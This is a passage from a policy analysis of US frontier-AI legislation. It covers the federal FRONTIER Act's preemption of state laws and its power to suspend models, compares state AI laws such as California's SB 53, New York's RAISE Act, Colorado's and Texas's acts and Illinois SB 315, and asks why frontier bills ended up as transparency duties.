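- Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.
- Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a breach lasting 30 days could cost $30 million.

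The federal definition of an incident would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials decided was not reportable under SB 53.

A federally licensed "independent verification organization" would also review developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would judge whether each company's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. This goes beyond the Illinois audit because the verifier could find a company's framework inadequate even if the company had followed it perfectly.

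The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge because a verifier must weigh uncertain gains, in medicine for example, against a small chance of mass death. The bill would also protect verifiers from suits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it also means a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

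### What section 9 would displace

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws that section 9(b) targets. The block in the June draft would have expired after three years, but section 9 has no end date.

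The word "new" could cause litigation, because California could argue that its duties date from 2025 and are not new. The sponsors' summary is evidence against that reading, but courts give the words of a statute more weight than a summary.

Use restrictions would mostly remain in force under the bill. Minnesota's election-deepfake law and the Illinois biometric act fall outside all three areas. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools may bind the companies that develop them, but it does not concern catastrophic risk. The bill's *savings clauses*, which list the state powers it leaves intact, further protect these laws. They preserve generally applicable laws, rules for people and businesses that use or deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules on a state's own purchases and use of AI. For example, states could still bring suits like California's against OpenAI, whose claims rest on general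 laws.

A state may not use the clause on users and deployers to impose duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. If a state law on banks' use of chatbots also required developers to test their models for fraud, the clause would preserve the rules for banks but not the testing duty. That duty might still survive because fraud is not one of section 9(b)'s subjects.

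Section 9(b) also does not mention deployment prohibitions. A state law that forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would not require disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. On a literal reading, the bill would therefore displace the milder laws that California and New York enacted but not the prohibition that both states gave up. A court might still find that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole. Even if the ban survived, a state could no longer demand the test results and incident reports it would need for enforcement.

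The bill could also leave state duties unenforceable for much of its first year, before the federal duties begin. Its preemption would apply as soon as it became law, because section 9 sets no later date, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits.

States would keep some role, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for federal penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protection. California's own whistleblower protection would probably survive, since it is not among the three subjects the bill would preempt.

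### A federal power to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure and would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

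Unlike the prohibition in SB 1047 and the first RAISE text, section 8 lets the developer proceed until the secretary intervenes. The secretary could act much faster than a court, and could stop a training run as well as a release. But the power would have no effect if the secretary was unwilling to use it, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same ground.

The standard may also be lower than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of grave harm. On a literal reading, a risk that exists now qualifies even if the harm is not close. Developers would probably argue that "imminent" must mean more than that.

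Some other federal proposals would also do more than require disclosure. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Blackburn's proposal would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The full name of her bill includes the goal of eliminating "Interstate Chaos", so support for one national rule does not always mean support for a weak one.

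### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both houses of the next Congress. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with *floor preemption*, which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosures and audits about AI systems that help to build new models. In her news release, she promised to provide the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

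A federal floor would require someone to decide which law protects people more, which will not always be clear. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but its list of incidents is narrower than the one in the July federal bill. If courts compared each provision separately, New York could keep its deadline for the incidents on its own list, and the federal rules would govern the rest. If they compared whole statutes, New York might lose the deadline because of its narrow list. Comparing provisions separately protects more people but leaves companies with several sets of rules, which they hoped a federal law would end.

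H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress enacts it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end a filibuster in the Senate. A president who wanted a minimally burdensome standard could also veto the bill.

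### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a national standard say companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, cited state laws that require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also warned that small businesses would suffer most, Keith reported. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption.

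The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden, because most bills fail. Thierer warned Congress of more than 1,000 pending AI bills in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, but only about a fifth of active bills became law, according to figures from the Consumer Federation of America (2025). CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while the federation cited a database with 219, presumably because the two used different definitions.

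The argument against a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for use restrictions than for frontier laws. Election-deepfake laws vary widely and can affect anyone who posts a video. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions and apply to a few developers, the largest of which can easily afford lawyers. Yet the FRONTIER Act would displace the nearly uniform frontier laws and preserve the deepfake laws.

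A better argument for that choice concerns where the harm occurs. A faked video of a candidate for the Minnesota legislature matters mainly in Minnesota, while a model that helps someone make a weapon could hurt people anywhere. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, concluded that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. Both work for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has campaigned against state frontier bills. They also argued that the bills in California and New York risked violating the commerce clause because their costs elsewhere would far exceed their local benefits. Courts may not agree, since in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on housing pigs whose meat is sold there, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

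Fiefia accepts part of this division. He told a panel in December 2026 that states should keep their authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks. He acted in Utah because Congress had not. This division makes sense only if Congress passes a law, because otherwise preemption would remove three state laws without replacing them.

Supporters of state authority also say that states can test ideas for Congress to copy, and the FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and Illinois had passed a yearly compliance audit requirement before the federal bill proposed one. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, Congress would have had none of these statutes to work from. Butler told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. States would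 then have little reason to go further, and courts would have only direct conflicts to resolve.

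## Were use restrictions easier to pass, and did they help the later bills?

Most biometric and deepfake laws passed by wide margins, but so did several frontier bills, and one of the most fiercely contested laws of the period, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, restricted a use. How hard a bill was to pass depended more on what organised businesses expected it to cost them than on whether it regulated a use or a model. There is little evidence that the use restrictions helped the frontier bills by setting a precedent, since the frontier bills borrowed a great deal from one another and almost nothing from the use restrictions.

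### Ten laws and bills compared

The table lists five use restrictions, then five frontier bills. The months run from introduction to the governor's decision, and a dash marks missing information.

| Law or bill | Months | Final votes | Organised opposition | Governor | Lost on the way | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA (2008) | 8 | House 113–0, Senate 42–0 | None known | Signed | Coverage of public agencies, banks and government contractors | Damages cut in 2024 |
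| California AB 2655, election deepfakes (2024) | 7 | Assembly 59–8 | X and Rumble, in court | Signed | — | Struck down in 2025 |
| Colorado SB 24-205, automated decisions (2024) | 1 | House 41–22, Senate 28–7 | Business and technology groups, some unions | Signed "with reservations" | — | Replaced in 2026 before taking effect |
| Texas TRAIGA, prohibited uses (2025) | 3 | House 121–17, Senate 31–0 | Business and free-market groups | Signed | Most duties on private companies | In force since January 2026 |
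| Minnesota nudification ban (2026) | — | 197–1 across both houses | xAI, in court | Became law | — | Lawsuit pending |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 8 | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | OpenAI, Meta, investors, trade bodies | Vetoed | New regulator, perjury penalty, fines without harm | — |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Trade bodies | Signed | Audits, nine-tenths of the maximum fine | In force since January 2026 |
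| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 9 | Senate almost unanimous | Technology companies | Signed on condition of changes | Deployment prohibition, injunctions | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | — | House committee unanimous | White House | Never reached him | — | Died in the Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | — | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 | — | Signed | — | Audits from 2028 |

The time a bill took depended mostly on the legislative calendar. Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days, so a bill introduced on 10 April had to pass by early May or fail. BIPA had no known opponents but still took about as long as SB 1047.

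The two groups do not differ clearly in their final votes either. Colorado's act drew the largest share of "no" votes in the table, 35 per cent of those cast in the House, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). SB 1047 drew 25 per cent in the California Assembly, where SB 53 drew 11 per cent and the deepfake law AB 2655 drew 12 per cent.

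Counting only "no" votes also understates opposition. A California bill needs a majority of all the seats in a house, however many members vote. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, explains that a legislator who does not want to vote against a colleague may abstain, which hinders a bill just as a "no" vote does. On the final version of SB 53, seven Assembly members voted against and 14 did not vote, according to LegiScan. Some of the 14 were probably absent, so between 7 and 21 of the 80 members opposed the bill.

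The use restrictions and the frontier bills seem to differ more clearly in governors' decisions and late amendments. All five use restrictions became law. Of the five frontier bills, Newsom vetoed one, Hochul signed another only after legislators promised to remove its main prohibition, and a third failed after the White House objected.

But the table makes use restrictions look easier to pass than they were, because it includes only those that passed. It does include frontier bills that failed, because there were so few frontier bills that each became well known. Governors in Louisiana and Virginia vetoed narrow deepfake bills. In May 2024, MultiState counted more than 600 AI bills introduced that year, of which 40 had been enacted. A fairer test is to look at use restrictions that businesses had a strong reason to fight, such as one in Colorado and one in Texas.

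### Colorado's act on automated decisions

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a home. It was a use restriction because a business's duties depended on how it used a system. A bank would have had duties for software that scored loan applicants but not for software that summarised its meetings.

Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, in which a system disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex. They also had to assess and manage these risks and tell consumers and regulators about them. A consumer who objected to a decision could demand an explanation. Each violation could cost up to $20,000, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025).

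The Colorado bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, borrowed heavily from a bill by Connecticut Senator James Maroney. The Connecticut bill died after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported that Colorado passed its version a day later, on the last day of the session. Governor Jared Polis had not said what he would do. The opposite results of two similar bills within two days suggest that much can depend on one governor.

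Colorado's bill passed quickly despite little support from witnesses. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses at a House committee hearing on 4 May. Only one supported the bill, one was neutral, and four opposed it, including two union representatives and the Denver chamber of commerce. The other eleven, who included bankers, insurers, hospitals, technology groups and the ACLU, wanted amendments. The committee approved the bill 7–4 that evening.

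Some companies welcomed the act. Workday, which sells human resources software, called it a critical first step. But the Consumer Technology Association urged Polis to reject the bill, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. He signed it on 17 May and asked legislators to improve it significantly before it took effect in 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said his signing statement sounded "more like a veto".

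Legislators failed to agree on changes in their 2025 session. Polis put the act on the agenda again that August, when he called a special session mainly to fix the state budget. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists, or three for every two legislators, to influence Rodriguez's bill to rewrite the act, according to an Axios Denver analysis quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*.

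Negotiators had the outline of a deal by Sunday night, but it fell apart on Monday over liability. Rodriguez's bill would have made developers and deployers *jointly and severally liable*, so either could have had to pay for all the harm a system caused. He removed provisions that would have protected companies in some circumstances, and the industry rejected the result. He then dropped the rewrite and instead postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. The House approved the delay 48–14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

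Simon saw this as proof of the act's resilience, since all that lobbying had delayed it by only a few months and had not removed any of its duties. But because of the delay, the act was still not in force when its opponents found stronger allies.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

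Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's original AI act on 27 April. Broadband Breakfast says the state rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits against it. Both accounts can be right, because a temporary order can pause a law without deciding whether it is valid. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser had already said he would not enforce the original act that summer while its replacement was pending.

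Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6. Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Mondaq, the new law removed the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

Under the new law, a bank must tell a loan applicant that it is using automated technology. If it refuses the loan, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can correct incorrect personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced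 by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado's SB 24-205, which limited uses of AI, lost its duty of care and became largely a set of notice and appeal rights, much as the frontier bills lost their deployment prohibitions. In the 2024 session that passed SB 24-205, the state also enacted a disclosure law for election deepfakes (listed by the law firm Steptoe as HB24-1147). That law mainly affected people who make and distribute political messages, while SB 24-205 affected employers, banks, insurers and hospitals across the state.

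### Why Texas kept the bans and dropped the duties

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, filed the first version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) on 23 December 2024 as HB 1709. He wanted a "red state model" that other Republican legislatures could copy. The bill would have banned some uses of AI and placed heavy duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems (Fortune, 2025). These duties resembled Colorado's and included taking reasonable care to prevent discrimination and completing a yearly impact assessment.

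Business and free-market groups objected, and Capriglione abandoned the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) noted that fellow Republicans had thought the Colorado language was too restrictive. On 14 March 2025 he introduced a replacement bill, HB 149, without most of the duties on private companies.

The new bill prohibited developing or deploying AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to produce child sexual abuse material. It also prohibited using AI to discriminate, but according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025), a worse outcome for one group is "not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. The bill barred government bodies from using AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics in ways that affect their rights or opportunities.

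Suppose an employer's software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, though nobody intended this. HB 1709 would have required the employer to take reasonable care to prevent it and to assess the software every year. The employer violates HB 149 only if it meant to discriminate. The change from HB 1709 to HB 149 also removed the kind of duty that the Justice Department later challenged in Colorado.

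The Texas case shows that a prohibition can be easier to pass than a duty that sounds milder. A company that does not intend to encourage suicide can comply with a ban on doing so at almost no cost, but it would have to pay staff or consultants for an impact assessment even if its software were perfectly fair.

HB 149 passed the House 146–3 in April, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). TCAI's *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025) reported that the Senate passed it 31–0 after exempting hospital districts and universities. On the final House vote, 17 members voted against it, up from 3, according to Open States' *Vote on HB 149* (2025).

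Even this bill had organised opponents. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted a veto because it thought the bill would hinder the technology. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. When he signed, he warned that if the moratorium passed, he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025).

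Texas legislators had much less trouble passing bills on sexual deepfakes. In the same session, they sent Governor Abbott bills to punish people who make or share them without consent, require age checks on websites that create them, and make social media platforms remove them on request.

Similarly, in Connecticut that year, Maroney's broad bill failed again because Lamont did not support it, while a ban on distributing sexual deepfakes without consent passed. Both bills regulated uses of AI rather than models, so that distinction cannot explain why one failed.

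### Does cost predict difficulty better?

In most of these cases, bills that would cost organised businesses less met less resistance. Bills that added little to companies' obligations generally passed easily, whether they regulated uses, like the final TRAIGA, or models, like SB 315 in Illinois, where companies already faced most of the duties elsewhere. Bills of both kinds ran into trouble when they threatened large costs or open-ended liability. Businesses fought SB 24-205 and HB 1709, which regulated uses, for much the same reasons as they fought SB 1047, which regulated models.

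The explanation also covers opponents outside business if losing a useful tool counts as a cost. Police groups got California's and Virginia's limits on face recognition lifted. In 2026, Colorado legislators shelved bills to restrict the authorities' use of licence-plate records and other surveillance data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* records. These use restrictions were narrow, but they would have taken a tool from an organised profession.

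BIPA is an exception if judged by its actual cost, because it met no resistance in 2008 but later produced settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody seems to have foreseen that cost, so the cost businesses expect while legislators are still deciding is the better predictor of resistance.

Utah's HB 286 is harder to explain, because the White House seems to have opposed it for reasons other than its cost. Minnesota's nudification ban is also hard to explain, because it passed 197–1 even though xAI, one of the wealthiest AI companies, objected strongly enough to sue. But xAI was a single company defending an unpopular function, so it was in a much weaker position than banks, hospitals and employers acting together.

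A law's cost to companies also doesn't predict whether it will survive in court. Election-deepfake laws cost most companies little and passed in dozens of states, but satirists with modest resources defeated several of them on free-speech grounds.

There is also a risk of circular reasoning in calling a bill costly because businesses opposed it, then explaining their opposition by its cost. SB 1047's supporters thought compliance would cost little because leading developers already claimed to do most of what the bill required, while its opponents thought the legal risk was enormous. Anyone who knows the bill was vetoed will probably find the opponents' view more convincing.

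Ten cases cannot settle the question, partly because the sample includes the best-known laws and several of the texts are copies of one another. The states also differ in party control, session length and their governors' views. A better study could start from the 1,046 AI bills that MultiState tracked in all 50 states in 2025. Researchers who did not know each bill's fate could estimate its cost to businesses from the text as introduced, then check whether costlier bills failed or were narrowed more often. They would need enough low-cost frontier bills and high-cost use restrictions to separate the effect of cost from that of bill type.

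### Evidence that earlier laws helped

The best evidence that one technology law helped another comes from Connecticut and Colorado. Pluribus News reported that Rodriguez and Maroney got to know each other through their work on data privacy. Both helped lead a bipartisan group of state legislators that met in late 2023 to develop common definitions for AI bills, and Capriglione also took part. Maroney's text then became the basis of Colorado's act, and Capriglione borrowed from the same framework in Texas.

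Experience with privacy laws, some of which require consent for biometric data, probably helped legislators write AI bills, but those bills were also use restrictions. Wiener, Gounardes and Bores wrote the frontier bills differently, with definitions based on computing power and catastrophic harm.

Hollywood links the two campaigns. In September 2024 Newsom signed two bills protecting performers from deepfakes of themselves, as GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* noted. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures, including Fran Drescher, president of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, urged him to sign SB 1047. We would expect shared coalitions like this if the precedent argument were right, but this is the only clear example, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway.

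After the veto, Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said California had missed a chance to lead as it had on data privacy and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. His use of earlier technology laws to support a frontier bill is some evidence for the argument. But neither example was a deepfake or biometric law, and he spoke too late to win the bill any votes.

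Use restrictions have more clearly helped stricter laws on the same subject. California's 2019 election-deepfake law applied for 60 days before an election, and a 2024 law extended that to 120 days (Fortune, 2024). Another 2024 law added duties for platforms. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools went further by restricting the companies that supply the technology, which makes it the use restriction most like a deployment prohibition. But it came in May 2026, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul had signed the amendment removing New York's prohibition, so it was too late to help those two bills, though it could help a future one.

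### Narrow laws as an alternative

Newsom used the narrow laws as a reason to reject a broad one, SB 1047, and they let him do so without seeming indifferent to AI's dangers. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, and called them the most comprehensive package in the nation. MultiState counted 18 in *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*.

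SB 1047 might still have failed without the narrow laws. Newsom had other objections to the bill's design, and a governor explaining a veto will naturally point to what he has signed. He then signed SB 53 a year later. In Connecticut, Maroney took some satisfaction from the deepfake ban when his broad bill failed in 2025, and Lamont signed a broad AI law the following year. Narrow laws may have made it easier to postpone broader ones, but they did not prevent them in either state.

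Federal bills are further evidence against the precedent argument. The 2025 moratorium threatened both deepfake laws and the states' power over models, which gave supporters of the deepfake laws a reason to defend that power. The June 2026 House draft also reached beyond frontier risks. Representative Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the draft would have displaced California's law on disclosing training data (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

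According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act treats the two kinds of law differently and leaves most use restrictions in place. Campaigners for deepfake laws therefore have less reason to oppose this bill than they had to oppose the moratorium. The popularity of use restrictions protected the frontier laws only while Congress threatened both kinds.

Comparing states doesn't clearly support either side. Illinois has the strictest biometric law and was the first state to require audits of frontier developers. But Texas had an early biometric law and the first election-deepfake law, and its legislators then cut their broad AI bill down to a list of banned uses. Minnesota has two of the country's harshest use restrictions but no frontier law. Party control predicts the frontier laws better than earlier use restrictions do. Democratic governors signed all three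 frontier laws, while both Democratic and Republican legislatures have passed deepfake laws.

### What the frontier bills took from one another

The frontier bills contain much better evidence of borrowing. The first RAISE text used SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million, its phrase "critical harm" and its ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also equal what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train.

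New York then replaced much of that text with language from SB 53, and Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act drew on the same definitions. SB 53 omits SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but New York kept it and Illinois adopted it. A rule from a bill that Newsom vetoed will therefore apply to many of the same companies under other states' laws.

It is hard to find similar borrowing from the use restrictions in the frontier-model bills. Wiener added a reasonable care standard to SB 1047 in August 2024, three months after Colorado's act adopted one, but judges have used that standard in negligence cases for generations, so he did not need to take it from Colorado. California and New York left enforcement of their frontier duties mainly to their attorneys general, and did not give injured people the right to sue that made BIPA so powerful. Drafters may have seen BIPA as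 a warning, although the sponsors do not seem to have said so.

Precedent seems to have helped in Illinois, where SB 315 met little opposition even though it added an audit to the duties other states had imposed. But the precedents were other frontier-model laws rather than use restrictions. Those laws required disclosure, and so far no state has built on them to forbid the release of a dangerous model.

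## Why did the frontier bills end as transparency duties?

Legislators in California and New York voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but none of the three states that now have frontier laws has such a ban in them. The best explanation is that companies resisted legal liability far more than they resisted publishing documents, and that governors could act on the companies' objections with a veto. The lack of an agreed test for a dangerous model helps explain why legislators required disclosure instead of writing a milder ban.

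### The provisions compared

The SB 1047 column follows AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and the last column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prohibition | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
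| Shutdown capability | Required | No | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Safety framework or protocol | Held to reasonable care | Company decides the content | Must appropriately reduce the risk | Company decides the content | Company decides the content |
| Incident report | 72 hours, for increased risk | 15 days, for listed incidents | 72 hours, for increased risk | 72 hours, for listed incidents | 72 hours, for listed incidents |
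| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The first version of New York's bill, as published by the State Senate, put the ban in a section misleadingly headed "Transparency requirements". Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that duties to install safeguards and hold back a model are "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

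### No agreed test of unreasonable risk

Bommasani and colleagues favoured disclosure partly because the science of testing AI was immature. The California committee that considered SB 53 described an "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international report on AI safety. The dilemma is that rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late.

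If this was the main reason for choosing disclosure, legislators should have postponed safety standards and collected as much information as they could in the meantime. They did postpone the standards, as SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to the California Legislature's analysis. But they also removed the audits and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, which they would not have done if they mainly wanted evidence.

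Two legislatures passed a ban despite the lack of a test for unreasonable risk. Courts often decide whether a company took such a risk with a new product, even when no one agreed on a test beforehand. SB 1047 also gave judges a list of factors for assessing a developer's care.

Developers had a stronger case when they complained that taking care would do little to protect them. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the data-policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists New York's ban under "strict liability", which means a defendant is responsible however careful it was. The label isn't quite right, because the state would still have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. But a developer could have run every known test and still lost if a judge thought the remaining risk was too high.

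The first RAISE text used an increased risk of critical harm as its test for reportable incidents, which created a similar problem. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that even a very small increase might count. The final act avoided this problem by using a narrower list.

The Illinois law fits this explanation well. Auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, which they can do without deciding how dangerous the developer's models are.

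### What companies could accept

SB 1047 would have exposed developers to much more than fines. The attorney general could have sought compensation and punitive damages, according to the text in AGORA. Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability to customers. A court could have held related companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. SB 53 has none of these provisions, and large developers already published much of what it requires.

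The cuts California's legislators made to SB 53 to satisfy opponents support this explanation. Publication still placed some burden on developers, however. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, and the California committee noted that model cards, the reports developers publish with new models, varied widely in detail. Trade bodies still opposed SB 53, and the audits they got removed would have created little liability, so companies seem to have resisted outside scrutiny as well, though less fiercely.

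The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that when New York dropped its ban, it also dropped the conditions that had limited developers' responsibility for harm done by others. Companies could more easily accept a broad definition once it determined what they had to write about instead of what they could release.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that competed with SB 315, shows the difference in value most clearly. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harm from its model if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a model had helped a terrorist release a pathogen and the victims' families had sued the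 developer for negligence, the developer could have defeated the suit by showing that it had published both documents on its website.

SB 3444 would have given developers a valuable protection in return for documents that most already produced. Legislators enacted SB 315, which leaves existing rights to sue in place but creates no new ones.

The yearly audits in Illinois's SB 315 can still fit this explanation, even though California's industry had fought a similar requirement, because they add little legal exposure. The maximum fine is $3 million for each violation after the first, and only the attorney general can seek it. According to the vendor blog Tech Jacks Solutions, the sponsors negotiated amendments with Anthropic and Senate Republicans. If so, at least one large developer helped shape the text, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence.

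### The governors' vetoes

In both California and New York, the legislature passed the ban, but the governor kept it from becoming law. Governors of states with large technology industries have reason to worry about companies moving away, and legislators can vote for a popular bill knowing that the governor may stop it.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because even states with little AI industry to lose have not passed a ban. Illinois went further than California with an audit requirement that its governor signed, but its legislators did not send him a ban.

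Several cuts also came before a governor had to decide. California's legislators took the audits out of SB 53, and New York's sponsors dropped theirs before the bill passed. Legislators may have been trying to avoid a veto, especially in California, where Newsom had just vetoed Senator Wiener's previous bill. That is hard to test, because a bill weakened to avoid a veto looks the same as one weakened for any other reason.

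Governors also objected to broad use restrictions. Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's bill on automated decisions, and Polis signed Colorado's with reservations. The veto is therefore better evidence of who made the decision than of why. Newsom and Hochul both had objections on the merits, and companies had lobbied both of them.

### The threat of federal preemption

State lawmakers also had reason to fear that Congress would override their laws, and a modest law similar to those in other states would be a less likely target. Danny Tobey of DLA Piper told Cybersecurity Law Report that California and New York had built "bicoastal pillars for what may become a de facto federal standard". Davis Wright Tremaine similarly stresses that Illinois used the same template, although Skadden sees Illinois's law as part of an emerging patchwork.

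All three laws include a procedure for accommodating a future federal rule, which Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 48 hours, for example, a state agency could recognise that rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rule instead. A developer that did so and missed the federal deadline would also violate state law.

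This option covers only incident reports in California and New York, but it also covers frameworks and audits in Illinois. Morrison Foerster argues that these clauses weaken the case for implied preemption because a company can comply with both state and federal law. The clauses would not protect the state laws if Congress expressly displaced them, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Federal pressure against state AI laws does not fit the timing well as an explanation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, months before Congress took up the moratorium on state AI laws. New York's legislators passed their ban while Congress was considering that moratorium, so the threat did not deter them. It may have influenced Hochul in December 2025, although by then she could also copy California's law. Illinois legislators added a new audit requirement five months after President Trump's executive order against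 state AI laws.

Utah's HB 286 fits the preemption explanation worst, because the White House opposed it even though it was modest and closely resembled SB 53. The threat of preemption better explains why the three laws are so similar than why they are mild.

### Harm without victims

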